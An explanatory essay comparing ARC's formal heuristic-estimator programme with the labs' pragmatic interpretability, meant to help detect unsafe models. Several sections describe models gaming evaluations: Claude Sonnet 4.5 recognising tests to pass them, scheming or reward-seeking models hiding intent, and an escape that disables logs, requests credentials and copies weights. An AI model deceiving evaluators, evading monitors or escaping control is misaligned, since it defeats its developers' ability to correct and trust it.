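# Worst-case formal explanation versus empirically tested interpretability: what standard should explanations of neural networks meet?

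## What the two standards are and where they came from

Neural networks, which underlie today's AI models, learn their behaviour from data, so nobody writes the rules they follow. Interpretability research studies the inside of a trained network to explain what it does. Much of the interest in it comes from safety, because developers who knew why a model behaves well could judge whether it will continue to. Researchers disagree about how good such an explanation has to be. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants formal explanations that an algorithm can use and that stay reliable even when the network is disposed to deceive. Teams at the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly work with partial accounts of a network's internals, which they test by experiment and judge by how useful they are.

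Suppose a company is about to release a model and wants to know whether it will ever sabotage its operators, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. ARC would accept an estimate of the probability that the model fails catastrophically on the inputs it is likely to receive. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of ARC's researchers, proposes that researchers watch the training run, record the structure that training adds to the network, calculate the probability from that structure, and then train the model further until the estimate is acceptably small. They would not first have to catch the model sabotaging something. ARC cannot yet do any of this for a model of commercial size.

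The laboratories would accept a measured rate, together with an experiment that gives some reason to trust the measurement. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. An Anthropic team then altered the model's internal state to weaken that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The new rate covers only the situations in the tests, so it can't establish what the model might ever do. But Anthropic had this corrected figure before the model's release, and ARC has no comparable figure for any such model.

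### Parts of a network and ways to test them

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and which stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes for one particular input. A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* borrows a simple example from an image network, in which a curve-detecting neuron in an early layer feeds another in a later layer. The weights between the two make up a small circuit.

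A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A *steering vector* is a direction added to or subtracted from the activations to change behaviour. Anthropic's intervention on Sonnet 4.5 used a steering vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a trained dictionary that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, with some error left over.

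*Ablation* removes an internal activation, and *patching* replaces it with one from another input. Both test what the activation causes. For example, if a single direction carries a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, the model should comply with them when a researcher ablates that direction. Nanda and colleagues count this claim among those about internals that an experiment can refute.

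The dispute matters mainly because of the possibility of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model has goals that its developers did not intend and behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves those goals. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a model whose only goal is to be deployed as broadly as possible. Such a model would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, so training would reinforce it and might make it smarter without correcting its goals. Developers would then see good test results from both safe and deceptive models. Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests is an ingredient of deceptive alignment but does not prove it, because a model can recognise a test without having a hidden aim. The broader term *adversarial model* covers any network whose goals or training dispose its computation to look safe to whoever inspects it while it behaves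 unsafely elsewhere.

### Coverage, reader and evidence

An explanation can be formal without being complete, and complete without being readable by a person. The main positions combine these three properties in different ways.

Researchers differ on how much of a neural network they aim to explain. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). DeepMind's team accepts a highly incomplete understanding if it proves useful. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that good explanations for every aspect of a model's behaviour will probably be too hard to find, and suggests concentrating on behaviours that could have catastrophic consequences. In effect, ARC would accept an explanation that leaves out a great deal, as long as nothing omitted would change the estimated risk of catastrophe.

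The approaches also differ in who, or what, the explanation is for. ARC intends its explanations for an algorithm. The formal description of a network's structure, which ARC calls *advice*, goes into an estimator, and people don't need to be able to read it. Gao wants circuits that people can follow, and reports that his team's are often simple enough to understand fully with a day's work. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a reply to both Gao and the DeepMind team, proposes something in between, where an AI assistant holds the full understanding and people see only part of it. The plan is to train the assistant to predict a model's outputs from the model's activations, and to force what it learns through a short list of concepts that people can inspect.

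The last difference is whether the evidence is inferred from tests or deduced from structure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of fifteen balls placed at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. To estimate the chance that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds, one could simulate the table many times and count. One could also reason from the dynamics that each ball soon becomes about equally likely to be anywhere on the table, so if the balls are treated as independent of one another, the chance is about 50%. This deduction assumes independence because an exact calculation would be hopeless.

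ARC calls an estimate of the second kind *mechanistic*. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in a network's outputs or in its parts. For example, a correlation between two neurons on 100 sample inputs does not justify assuming that they are correlated in general. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" beyond this rule. It also makes an exception for the world outside the model. How often people ask for homework help can only be measured, and ARC's researcher is willing to learn it from samples. The reason is that training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in that way.

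Under this rule, most of the evidence in interpretability counts as inference from tests, including the evidence for Gao's circuits. His team replaces every activation outside a circuit with its average value over the training data and checks that the model still shows the behaviour. So "full understanding" in Gao's sense is complete and human-readable, but it still relies on experiments and would not by itself meet ARC's standard.

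### Senses of "worst case"

The *Heuristic explanations* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of the field, lists the target of ARC's agenda simply as "Worst Case". The phrase has at least three meanings in this debate.

"Worst case" can refer to inputs, meaning what the network does on the most damaging input anyone could give it. ARC has a milder target, the probability of catastrophe over a distribution of inputs. This is an average, so a disastrous input counts only in proportion to how often it occurs. Such inputs may be too rare to find by testing. A failure that occurs once in a hundred million conversations will probably not appear in a million test conversations, yet a model that holds a billion conversations will produce about ten such failures. ARC calls the task of estimating these rates *low probability estimation*.

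"Worst case" can also refer to the models that training might produce. A method then works in the worst case if it works for any of them, including a network that hides its own workings. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask for strategies that hold however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn. ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle* (MSP), has both an average-case and a worst-case form. The average-case form is that some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over networks with random weights. The worst-case form is that the estimator does so for every network, given suitable advice. Trained networks are far from typical random ones, so a safety argument needs something closer to the worst-case form.

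The remaining sense is a way of doing research. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes it as a game between a builder, who proposes a training scheme, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which the scheme fails. The running example is an AI that guards a diamond and picks its actions by predicting what a camera will show. The AI may tamper with the camera, so the builder wants a second component, the "reporter", to say whether the diamond is still there. The builder proposes to train the reporter on situations simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer, hoping it stays honest in harder ones. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to say whatever a human watching the footage would believe. This reporter and an honest one give identical answers to the training questions. They differ only in the cases where an honest answer matters, when the AI fakes the footage in a way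 that no human can detect.

The builder may then argue that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent. If that argument fails, the scheme is rejected, however unlikely the scenario is. *My research methodology* shows how broadly Christiano interprets "plausible". He considers a story in which an AI predicts the world through a detailed low-level simulation of physics, and finds the story inconsistent because the computer would have to simulate itself in the same detail. He then concludes that an AI with a coarser but still alien model of the world would raise the same problem for the scheme, so he keeps the objection.

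The game lets researchers discard ideas quickly, without building anything. ARC acknowledges that the method may miss strategies that exploit structure found in realistic models. This is a serious drawback if real networks turn out to be more orderly than the cases the breaker invents.

### Proof and empirical adequacy

None of this requires proof. Christiano wrote in *My research methodology* that he did not expect one, and that the best realistic outcome was convincing arguments plus some years of failed attempts to find a plausible story of failure. ARC later gave a technical reason. A proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, even when those interactions are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. For example, proving something about the late curve detector from the early one would require ruling out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that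 cancels the signal. ARC would rather assume that no such detector exists, and revise the estimate if someone points one out. The resulting explanation is *defeasible*, meaning that new information can overturn it.

The laboratories' standard resembles one from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that science aims for theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that their claims about observable things and events are true. Someone can accept a theory of electrons as empirically adequate and stay agnostic about whether electrons exist. The term is weaker when applied to neural networks. Van Fraassen required a theory to fit all observable events, including those that nobody ever observes, whereas an empirically adequate account of a model's internals need only match the tests that researchers have run, and it is not presented as complete.

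The steering result on Sonnet 4.5 fits this description because it depended on what happened when the team subtracted the vector, and did not require the claim that the vector captured everything the model computes about tests. But the laboratories do not use van Fraassen's label for their work. DeepMind's team calls its approach *pragmatic interpretability* and judges it by results on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success should indicate progress towards a safety goal.

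### From 2021 to 2026

ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* in December 2021 and hoped that by the end of 2022 it would make significant progress on the problem, or at least see clearly why it was hard. Its formal programme began in November 2022 with *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, in which Christiano and colleagues proposed looking for a "heuristic estimator". Unlike a proof checker, which gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, the estimator would always return a best guess and update it as new arguments came in. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have and knew of no estimator with all six. ARC has since abandoned most of the approaches in the 2021 report in favour of this one. By the time of the Shallow Review's 2025 survey, ARC's immediate goal was to match the accuracy of sampling.

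DeepMind's interpretability team was meanwhile trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it announced that over the preceding year it had abandoned that goal for pragmatic work, partly because it was disappointed with the field's progress. Gao's defence of full understanding appeared within days, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* followed on 18 December. In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for any ambitious interpretability programme. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

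The formal camp is smaller. The Shallow Review estimates that ARC's agenda has the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers and pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60.

In August 2026 Christiano announced that he had returned to ARC as executive director, to spend at least six months on its research agenda. He described ambitious interpretability as close to ARC's own work and said the two should be judged the same way, though he thought ARC's version significantly more likely to succeed. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation in September. He sits on the committee that, according to the OpenAI Foundation, oversees safety and security practices across the company.

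## ARC's case for explanations that hold against a deceptive model

ARC's argument starts from how developers correct a model. They build environments in which it can misbehave, penalise it when it does, and keep training until the penalties become rare. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano worries that this may only teach a model to try harder to avoid penalties. Such a *reward-seeking* model needs no long-term plan. It pursues a good score on its current task and cheats when it expects no penalty. If it were capable enough, it could cheat by escaping human control. Its developers would try to notice the escape, regain control and retrain it, so the model would have a reason to keep them from noticing.

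A *scheming* model is deceptively aligned and has long-term goals of its own. Christiano thinks a model could develop such goals partly because its training data contains many examples of agents pursuing ambitious goals.

Suppose that an aligned model A and a scheming model B give the same outputs on every training input. Any penalty that depends only on those outputs will be the same for both. The models differ only on inputs that training left out, such as a real chance to seize the computers they run on. Developers can try to stage that chance, but Christiano thinks current systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them. So B passes the staged version too, and developers can't infer from the test how B would act given a real chance, which is what they needed to know.

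This doesn't show that training will produce B. Even when two models have equal penalties, training can be more likely to produce one than the other, and much alignment research is meant to shift those odds by adjusting the training process. Christiano calls this work promising, but all of it depends on the details of training making a difference. Very capable models might learn to game their training regardless of those details. Monitoring could also fail once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out. Christiano concedes that nobody knows whether more training of the current kind would produce models that robustly seek reward. ARC wants a method that would work even if it did.

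In a reply to a comment on the post, Christiano contrasts two ways to get a model that behaves well beyond its training inputs. Developers can minimise a loss (the quantity that training reduces) on the training inputs and shape the process so that the model also behaves well elsewhere. Or they can minimise a loss that already includes what the model would do in situations nobody can stage in a laboratory. ARC is trying to do the second, so it needs to estimate behaviour that no test has shown.

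### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour applies to the whole network, every part of it, and anything researchers compute from it. Michael Winer, who wrote ARC's overview *A Mike's-Eye View*, gives the extreme example of a researcher who carefully deduces a very complicated object from the weights, runs it on 100 samples and reports the average. Relying on that average breaks the rule, because the object, like the network, could behave differently on inputs that weren't sampled.

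ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme example of the rule. A network takes *n*-bit strings as input. A simple argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0, and nothing else is known about it. It is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because it counts a 1 for each input checked and a 0 for all the others. For 100-bit inputs, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

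This looks perverse, because if an output of 1 meant a catastrophe, a hundred catastrophes in a row would leave the estimate close to zero. ARC answers that if the network really does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should return 1 once it receives that explanation. Any protection therefore has to come from the explanation, since the rule alone doesn't make an estimate cautious. An estimator with a poor explanation can do much worse than sampling, but the worst-case form of the matching sampling principle implies that good enough advice always exists.

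In other cases the mechanistic answer is clearly better. Winer asks whether the numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 for even and −1 for odd, and the goal is to estimate the average. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1. Sampling puts the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start from zero, treat the numbers as unrelated to one another, and answer 40/2³⁰, which is about 0.00000004. This answer assumes that the scores balance out on average, which mathematicians have proved, and that one number's score carries no information about another's, which nobody has proved. ARC claims that if the second assumption is wrong, there is an argument showing why, and the estimator could use that argument as advice. It doesn't claim that anyone will prove the assumption.

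Winer also describes the idea informally as breaking a big, terrifying object into pieces that can't conspire, though he suspects this version is weaker than the full idea. Analysing a network one neuron at a time would not achieve this, because deception, like all cognition, lies in how the components interact. Each piece therefore has to be both simple and independent of the rest. A neuron's output is a simple function of the activations that feed into it, but its behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons. Many of ARC's algorithms instead express the final estimate as a combination of *subjectively uncorrelated* terms, meaning that a smart gambler with limited computing power would see no reason to expect one term to be high because another was.

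This helps because uncorrelated errors partly cancel. When an estimate adds up 10,000 terms, each with a typical error of 1, the total will typically be off by about 100 if the errors are uncorrelated, but by about 10,000 if they all point the same way. The gambler's judgement is still only a best guess, and if a network's errors did line up, the advice would need to describe the structure that caused this.

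### The pipeline

To align a powerful model, ARC suggests starting with a *catastrophe detector*, a program that defines failure by marking each of the model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or not (0). Developers might build it from several language models that investigate whether an output is suspicious. They would then search for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while adjusting the model to make catastrophes as unlikely as possible on those inputs.

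Both searches need the probability of catastrophe, which the estimator would calculate using advice recorded during training. Winer mentions a model that learns that certain compounds make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. People who don't know about the ozone damage might approve a refrigerator that uses them. Under ARC's plan, the fact would enter the advice as the model learned it, so the estimated probability of catastrophe would go up. Arguments from cryptography suggest that extracting all such facts from the finished weights would be infeasible.

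The estimator also needs a description of the inputs, which ARC allows it to get from samples. In Winer's simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve of known width and unknown centre. The estimator uses the samples to estimate the centre, then deduces the model's average output over the whole curve. Its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, as it is when one runs every sample through the model and averages the outputs, but the estimator's error is smaller for the same number of samples. The inputs to a chatbot have a much more complicated distribution, and ARC has spent very little time on them.

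Finally, developers would train the model against the estimate. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked why the model wouldn't then learn to game the explanation, as it might have gamed behavioural tests. Christiano replied that a behavioural loss can't depend on what a model does outside the training inputs, so an adversarial model only has to match the desired behaviour on those inputs. A mechanistic loss would detect how the model is thinking and penalise it if that thinking would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. He added that ARC would still evaluate any such algorithm against a schemer that pursues a low loss as a means of taking over. This explains well what the method has to achieve, but ARC does not yet have one to evaluate.

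ARC has made the most progress on one part of its plan, estimators for networks with random weights. It is much less sure how to turn structure into advice, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in this area. He thinks finding good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

### Catastrophes too rare to sample

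Low probability estimation is useful for training as well as measurement. If a million test runs contain no catastrophe, the measured rate is zero and developers can't train the model to lower it, but they can still train it to lower an estimated probability of one in a hundred million.

ARC gives a deliberately simple example of how structure could help. Suppose that researchers look inside the catastrophe detector and find that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. Suppose they also understand the model and its inputs well enough to see that the conditions are independent. If each condition holds for one output in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling alone would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Researchers who know the structure can estimate each condition separately, with about a million runs each, or 3 million altogether.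 (Even this gives only a rough figure, since a million runs will contain about one instance of each condition.)

Nearly all of the reduction in runs comes from assuming that the three conditions are independent. Suppose the conditions are that the output switches off a log, requests new credentials and copies the model's weights to an outside server. These could well be independent in a model that does them only by accident, but a scheming model that tried to escape would do all three together. If it did so once in a billion conversations, each condition would still hold about once in a million outputs, and the 3 million runs would almost certainly contain no escape. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would then be too low by a factor of a billion. So the claim of independence has to be based on the model's structure, and an explanation that missed the scheming would make the model look safer than it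 is. A fully mechanistic estimate would also have to deduce the three one-in-a-million rates, which the example gets by counting.

Under *Returning to ARC*, another commenter asked what a successful explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano answered that it would never output "the program isn't trying to win", but that a user could ask for the program's probability of winning a particular game. That probability would be lower in games where the program wasn't trying, because the explanation has to capture how trying leads to winning. For takeover attempts, the user could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. Christiano expects that probability to spike when a model starts trying to take over.

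### Outputs that look good for the wrong reasons

Christiano acknowledges that the question about investigating an incident has a gap, because a model might take over in a way the investigators would never notice. A catastrophe detector has the same weakness if the model is smarter than the detector. *Eliciting latent knowledge* posed this problem with its example of a diamond and a tampered camera. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, though they would be "far from bulletproof".

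ARC hopes to cover the remaining cases with mechanistic anomaly detection. Normally, the footage looks fine because the diamond is there. If ARC could explain why the footage looks fine in the training data, an algorithm could check whether the same explanation holds for new footage. Footage that looked fine because somebody had tampered with the camera would then count as an anomaly, even if no human could see anything wrong. Winer says this would solve deceptive alignment and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

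He also says that nobody has stated the hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't begin to explain how it would work, and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the problem is mostly on hold while ARC works out why models get a low loss at all. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of the pipeline, but without it the rest of the plan depends heavily on the catastrophe detector, and a low estimate would be weak evidence about a model that could fool the detector.

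### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. This is similar to his overall probability of an AI takeover, but he calls that a bit of a coincidence, since developers might badly apply methods that are good enough in principle, or researchers might find other methods in time if the existing ones fail.

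ARC's success depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. When a computation has surprised mathematicians and physicists, they have in essentially every case eventually understood the result well enough to predict it. The second, which he considers less than 50% likely, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so that if gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training) can find a behaviour, it can also find the explanation.

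He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, including those trained on real-world data, and answer questions about their behaviour that sampling can't. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of removing the whole risk would cut it to 18%, so he must be assuming that success would leave some of the risk in place, or that some of the benefit would have come without ARC's current work.

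Christiano wants to start before existing methods fail because he expects little time afterwards. He thinks slowing down AI development would probably gain months or years, and immediate threats would take up much of people's attention. He also doesn't expect the failure itself to be instructive. A model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to get reward already shows the relevant behaviour, and a smarter model could do the same to a government. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

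In September, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He said the numbers express his beliefs and don't come from a model that could make them precise. He also wrote that fully automating AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. If it takes only several months, ARC would have almost no time to finish its research.

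### Two objections

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought the phrase "existing methods" gave the field too much credit. They said that most of what developers do in the name of alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) in environments vaguely associated with good behaviour. They added that a recent wave of cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, even though developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. They thought no method in use had a chance of scaling further.

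Christiano replied that he does count adjusting the training environments and having a language model monitor a deployed model's traffic as existing methods. He believes developers could push such methods much harder than they do now, and he gives them better odds than the commenter does. The comparison of incident rates would be useful evidence, but the commenter gave no figures. If the commenter is right, 20–30% is too low and a backup plan like ARC's is worth more. Christiano acknowledges that his own view gives a reason not to work at ARC. If existing methods could succeed and the main danger is that developers will apply them badly, many researchers would do more good by helping developers apply them better.

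The other objection is that nothing inside a model can settle whether it is aligned. A commenter argued that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result. To judge whether an employee acted as the manager intended, one has to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether changed circumstances justified departing from the instructions. The weights determine what the model computes, but not which differences in the computation matter to people. The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system accessed data it shouldn't have or took an irreversible action without confirmation.

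The objection matters little for low probability estimation, because there the definition of catastrophe comes from outside the model. It is more serious for the broader aim of producing an aligned system, because the pipeline then needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He would like an AI to help its users stay safe and learn about the world, and to defer to their future selves on hard questions. But the AI must then make the world better by the users' eventual judgement without manipulating that judgement, and Winer regards distinguishing improvement from manipulation as an unsolved technical problem.

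Christiano came closest to answering this in a reply to a separate comment, which asked how an explanation would preserve the meaning of the property people care about. He said that ARC is studying computations for now, where the meaning is precise, and will move on to observable events that are still easy to define. The hard part, he said, is referring to something like the diamond itself, which lacks a good definition. He hopes to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. He has some thoughts about why that should work, but says they are far from a complete story.

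## How ARC defines and scores a formal explanation

ARC's formal work starts from a rule for guessing quantities that nobody can calculate exactly. Often the averages of two quantities, E[X] and E[Y], are easy to find, but the average of their product, E[XY], is not. Christiano and colleagues propose E[X] × E[Y] as the default guess for E[XY] until someone finds a relationship between X and Y. They call this the *presumption of independence*.

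Suppose, for example, that a very small network takes a number z from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), computes ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and multiplies the two. A *ReLU* is a common component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each factor has an average of about 0.399, so the default guess for the average of the product is 0.399² ≈ 0.159. But both factors depend on the same z. Since z and −z can't both be positive, at least one factor is always 0, and so is the product. The *covariance* of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X] × E[Y]. Here it is about −0.159, and adding it to the default guess gives the correct average of 0.

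Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. A random number below some large N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N. To estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, they can treat the two events as independent and multiply the probabilities, which predicts about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. They then correct for ways in which the events are not independent. For example, if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

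The same default guess, applied to x and x + 1, predicts with probability 1 that both are prime for infinitely many x. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities reflect only uncertainty about whether unrelated events happen to line up. The probabilities don't account for the possibility that someone will notice a connection, so an estimate of 100% can still fall to zero.

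Such connections can be hard to spot. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the default reasoning predicts that whole-number solutions exist but are very rare. In fact there are none, because of an identity that turns any solution into infinitely many larger ones. Analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

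### Why ARC does not ask for proof

No new observation can overturn a valid proof, because the proof has already ruled out every connection that could matter. ARC thinks this standard is too demanding for a large network, as in the curve-detector example. Each interaction adds what ARC calls an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst about each, so the guarantee gets looser as the terms accumulate. Checking more cases, up to running every possible input, can tighten the guarantee, but then the proof becomes far too long.

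Much of the difficulty is in proving that structure is absent. Almost everyone expects a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be 0, because nothing suggests that the digits follow a pattern, yet nobody can prove it. The earlier example of balls on a frictionless pool table has the same problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that if every ball happened to start out moving almost straight up and down the table, the balls might never collide or leave the left half. The estimate would also be completely wrong for a physical system in which life evolved, so proving an estimate of this kind for a large system would require proving that life is unlikely to arise in it.

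Without a proof, researchers could miss a dangerous connection, as in the earlier example of a scheming model that tries to escape. ARC argues that a thorough enough search for structure should make the estimate robust. It has therefore spent most of its formal work since 2022 trying to define what counts as thorough enough.

### What a good estimator should satisfy

The heuristic estimator that ARC began looking for in 2022 would take a mathematical expression and a set of formal arguments about it, and would return a default guess if it received no arguments. The six properties that Christiano and colleagues wanted are as follows:

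- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so that the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Any proof that X is at least 0 can be rewritten as an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
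- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Some simple estimators violate even these obvious-looking properties. One such estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator assigns ½ to each of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). These estimates sum to 2, although the four products must sum to 1 because exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0.

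Christiano and colleagues deliberately left off the list the requirement that more arguments should always improve the estimate, although it is an attractive property. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the estimator's default guess for A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should move the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new guess is worse than the old one. They add that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some, so it matters a great deal where an estimator's arguments come from.

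Later work tried to define a reasonable estimator more precisely. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studied estimators for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and similar gates. It focused on two of the properties, additivity and respect for proofs, and found that an estimator can have both and still give unreasonable answers.

ARC then looked for a further property in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). The idea was that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it could then correct them in advance. For example, before any calculation, the best guess for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120 is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the guess to 90.5. The digit for √102 will move it again, but there is no way to tell in which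 direction. So the estimator's current prediction of its guess after learning that digit should be 90.5.

ARC tried to state this idea formally in two ways. One version requires the estimator's forecast of its own later estimate to equal its present estimate, as in the example. But a programmer could satisfy this by adding a special rule for questions about the estimator itself. The requirement also doesn't directly constrain the estimator's answers to ordinary questions, so it gives little help to anyone trying to build an estimator.

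The other version, which ARC calls *accuracy*, requires that the estimator's actual errors, over a probability distribution of problems, average to zero and be uncorrelated with certain chosen predictors, such as simpler estimates of the same quantity. Linear regression, which finds the best-fitting weighted sum of the predictors, would satisfy this, but ARC had difficulty with two natural problems.

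The first was to estimate the average product of many correlated normal variables. The exact answer is a very large sum, with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Some parts of the sum are easy to compute, so they are natural predictors. But ARC showed that finding the right regression weights for just two such parts can be as hard as 3SAT, a standard problem with no known efficient algorithm.

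The second was to estimate the *permanent* of a square matrix. To calculate it, one picks an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies these entries, and adds up the products for every possible choice. ARC had three rough estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the total of all the entries. Regression over random matrices combines them by adding multiples of the row and column estimates and subtracting a multiple of the total-based estimate. For a matrix with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the permanent and the row and column estimates are all 0, but the total-based estimate is positive. Regression therefore gives a negative answer, which is impossible for a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the total-based estimate correctly gives 0, but this sensible rule fails the accuracy requirement.

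ARC rejected accuracy as a standard and left open how to formalise unpredictable errors. A standard that seems obvious for an ideal reasoner may be impossible for an efficient algorithm to meet, or may force it to give silly answers.

### Carrying an estimate through the layers

Even without a general definition, researchers can apply the presumption of independence to a network one layer at a time. The simplest method is *mean propagation*, which tracks only the average value of each part and treats the parts as independent. ARC gives the example of the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). If each input is a fair coin flip, each half is true a quarter of the time, so mean propagation estimates the average output as 1/16. The correct value is 1/8, because the output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1, and mean propagation counts x₂ twice.

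*Covariance propagation* also tracks how pairs of activations vary together. It models a layer's activations as a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), calculates how the next layer would change that distribution, and replaces the result with the best-fitting normal distribution. For the network that multiplies ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), this recovers the covariance of −0.159, so the estimate is exact. In general the method is only approximate. For instance, ReLU(z) is never negative, but a normal variable with the same mean and variance sometimes is.

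Covariances can also miss structure that only appears among three or more quantities. Let X and Y be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. No two of these variables are correlated, so an estimate that uses only their means and covariances would give XYZ an average of 0, but XYZ always equals 1. *Cumulants* extend means and covariances to larger groups of variables, and the cumulant of X, Y and Z is 1. *Cumulant propagation* estimates the cumulants of one layer from those of the layer before. It can't handle a ReLU directly, so ARC first approximates the ReLU by a polynomial, which involves only sums and products.

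An estimator can't track every cumulant, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 means, about 500,000 variances and covariances, and about 167 million third-order cumulants. The advice π might therefore list the few third-order cumulants that matter in a particular network, or identify the covariances worth keeping.

Christiano and colleagues found that an estimator of this kind often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. Propagating layer by layer can also lose information that a later layer needs. For example, one layer might take an input x, compute a bit h(x) so complicated that it looks like a coin flip, and pass on both x and h(x). If the next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 when the two copies agree, the output is always 1. But a model that keeps only simple statistics of the first layer would treat the two copies as unrelated and estimate the output at ½.

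### The matching sampling principle

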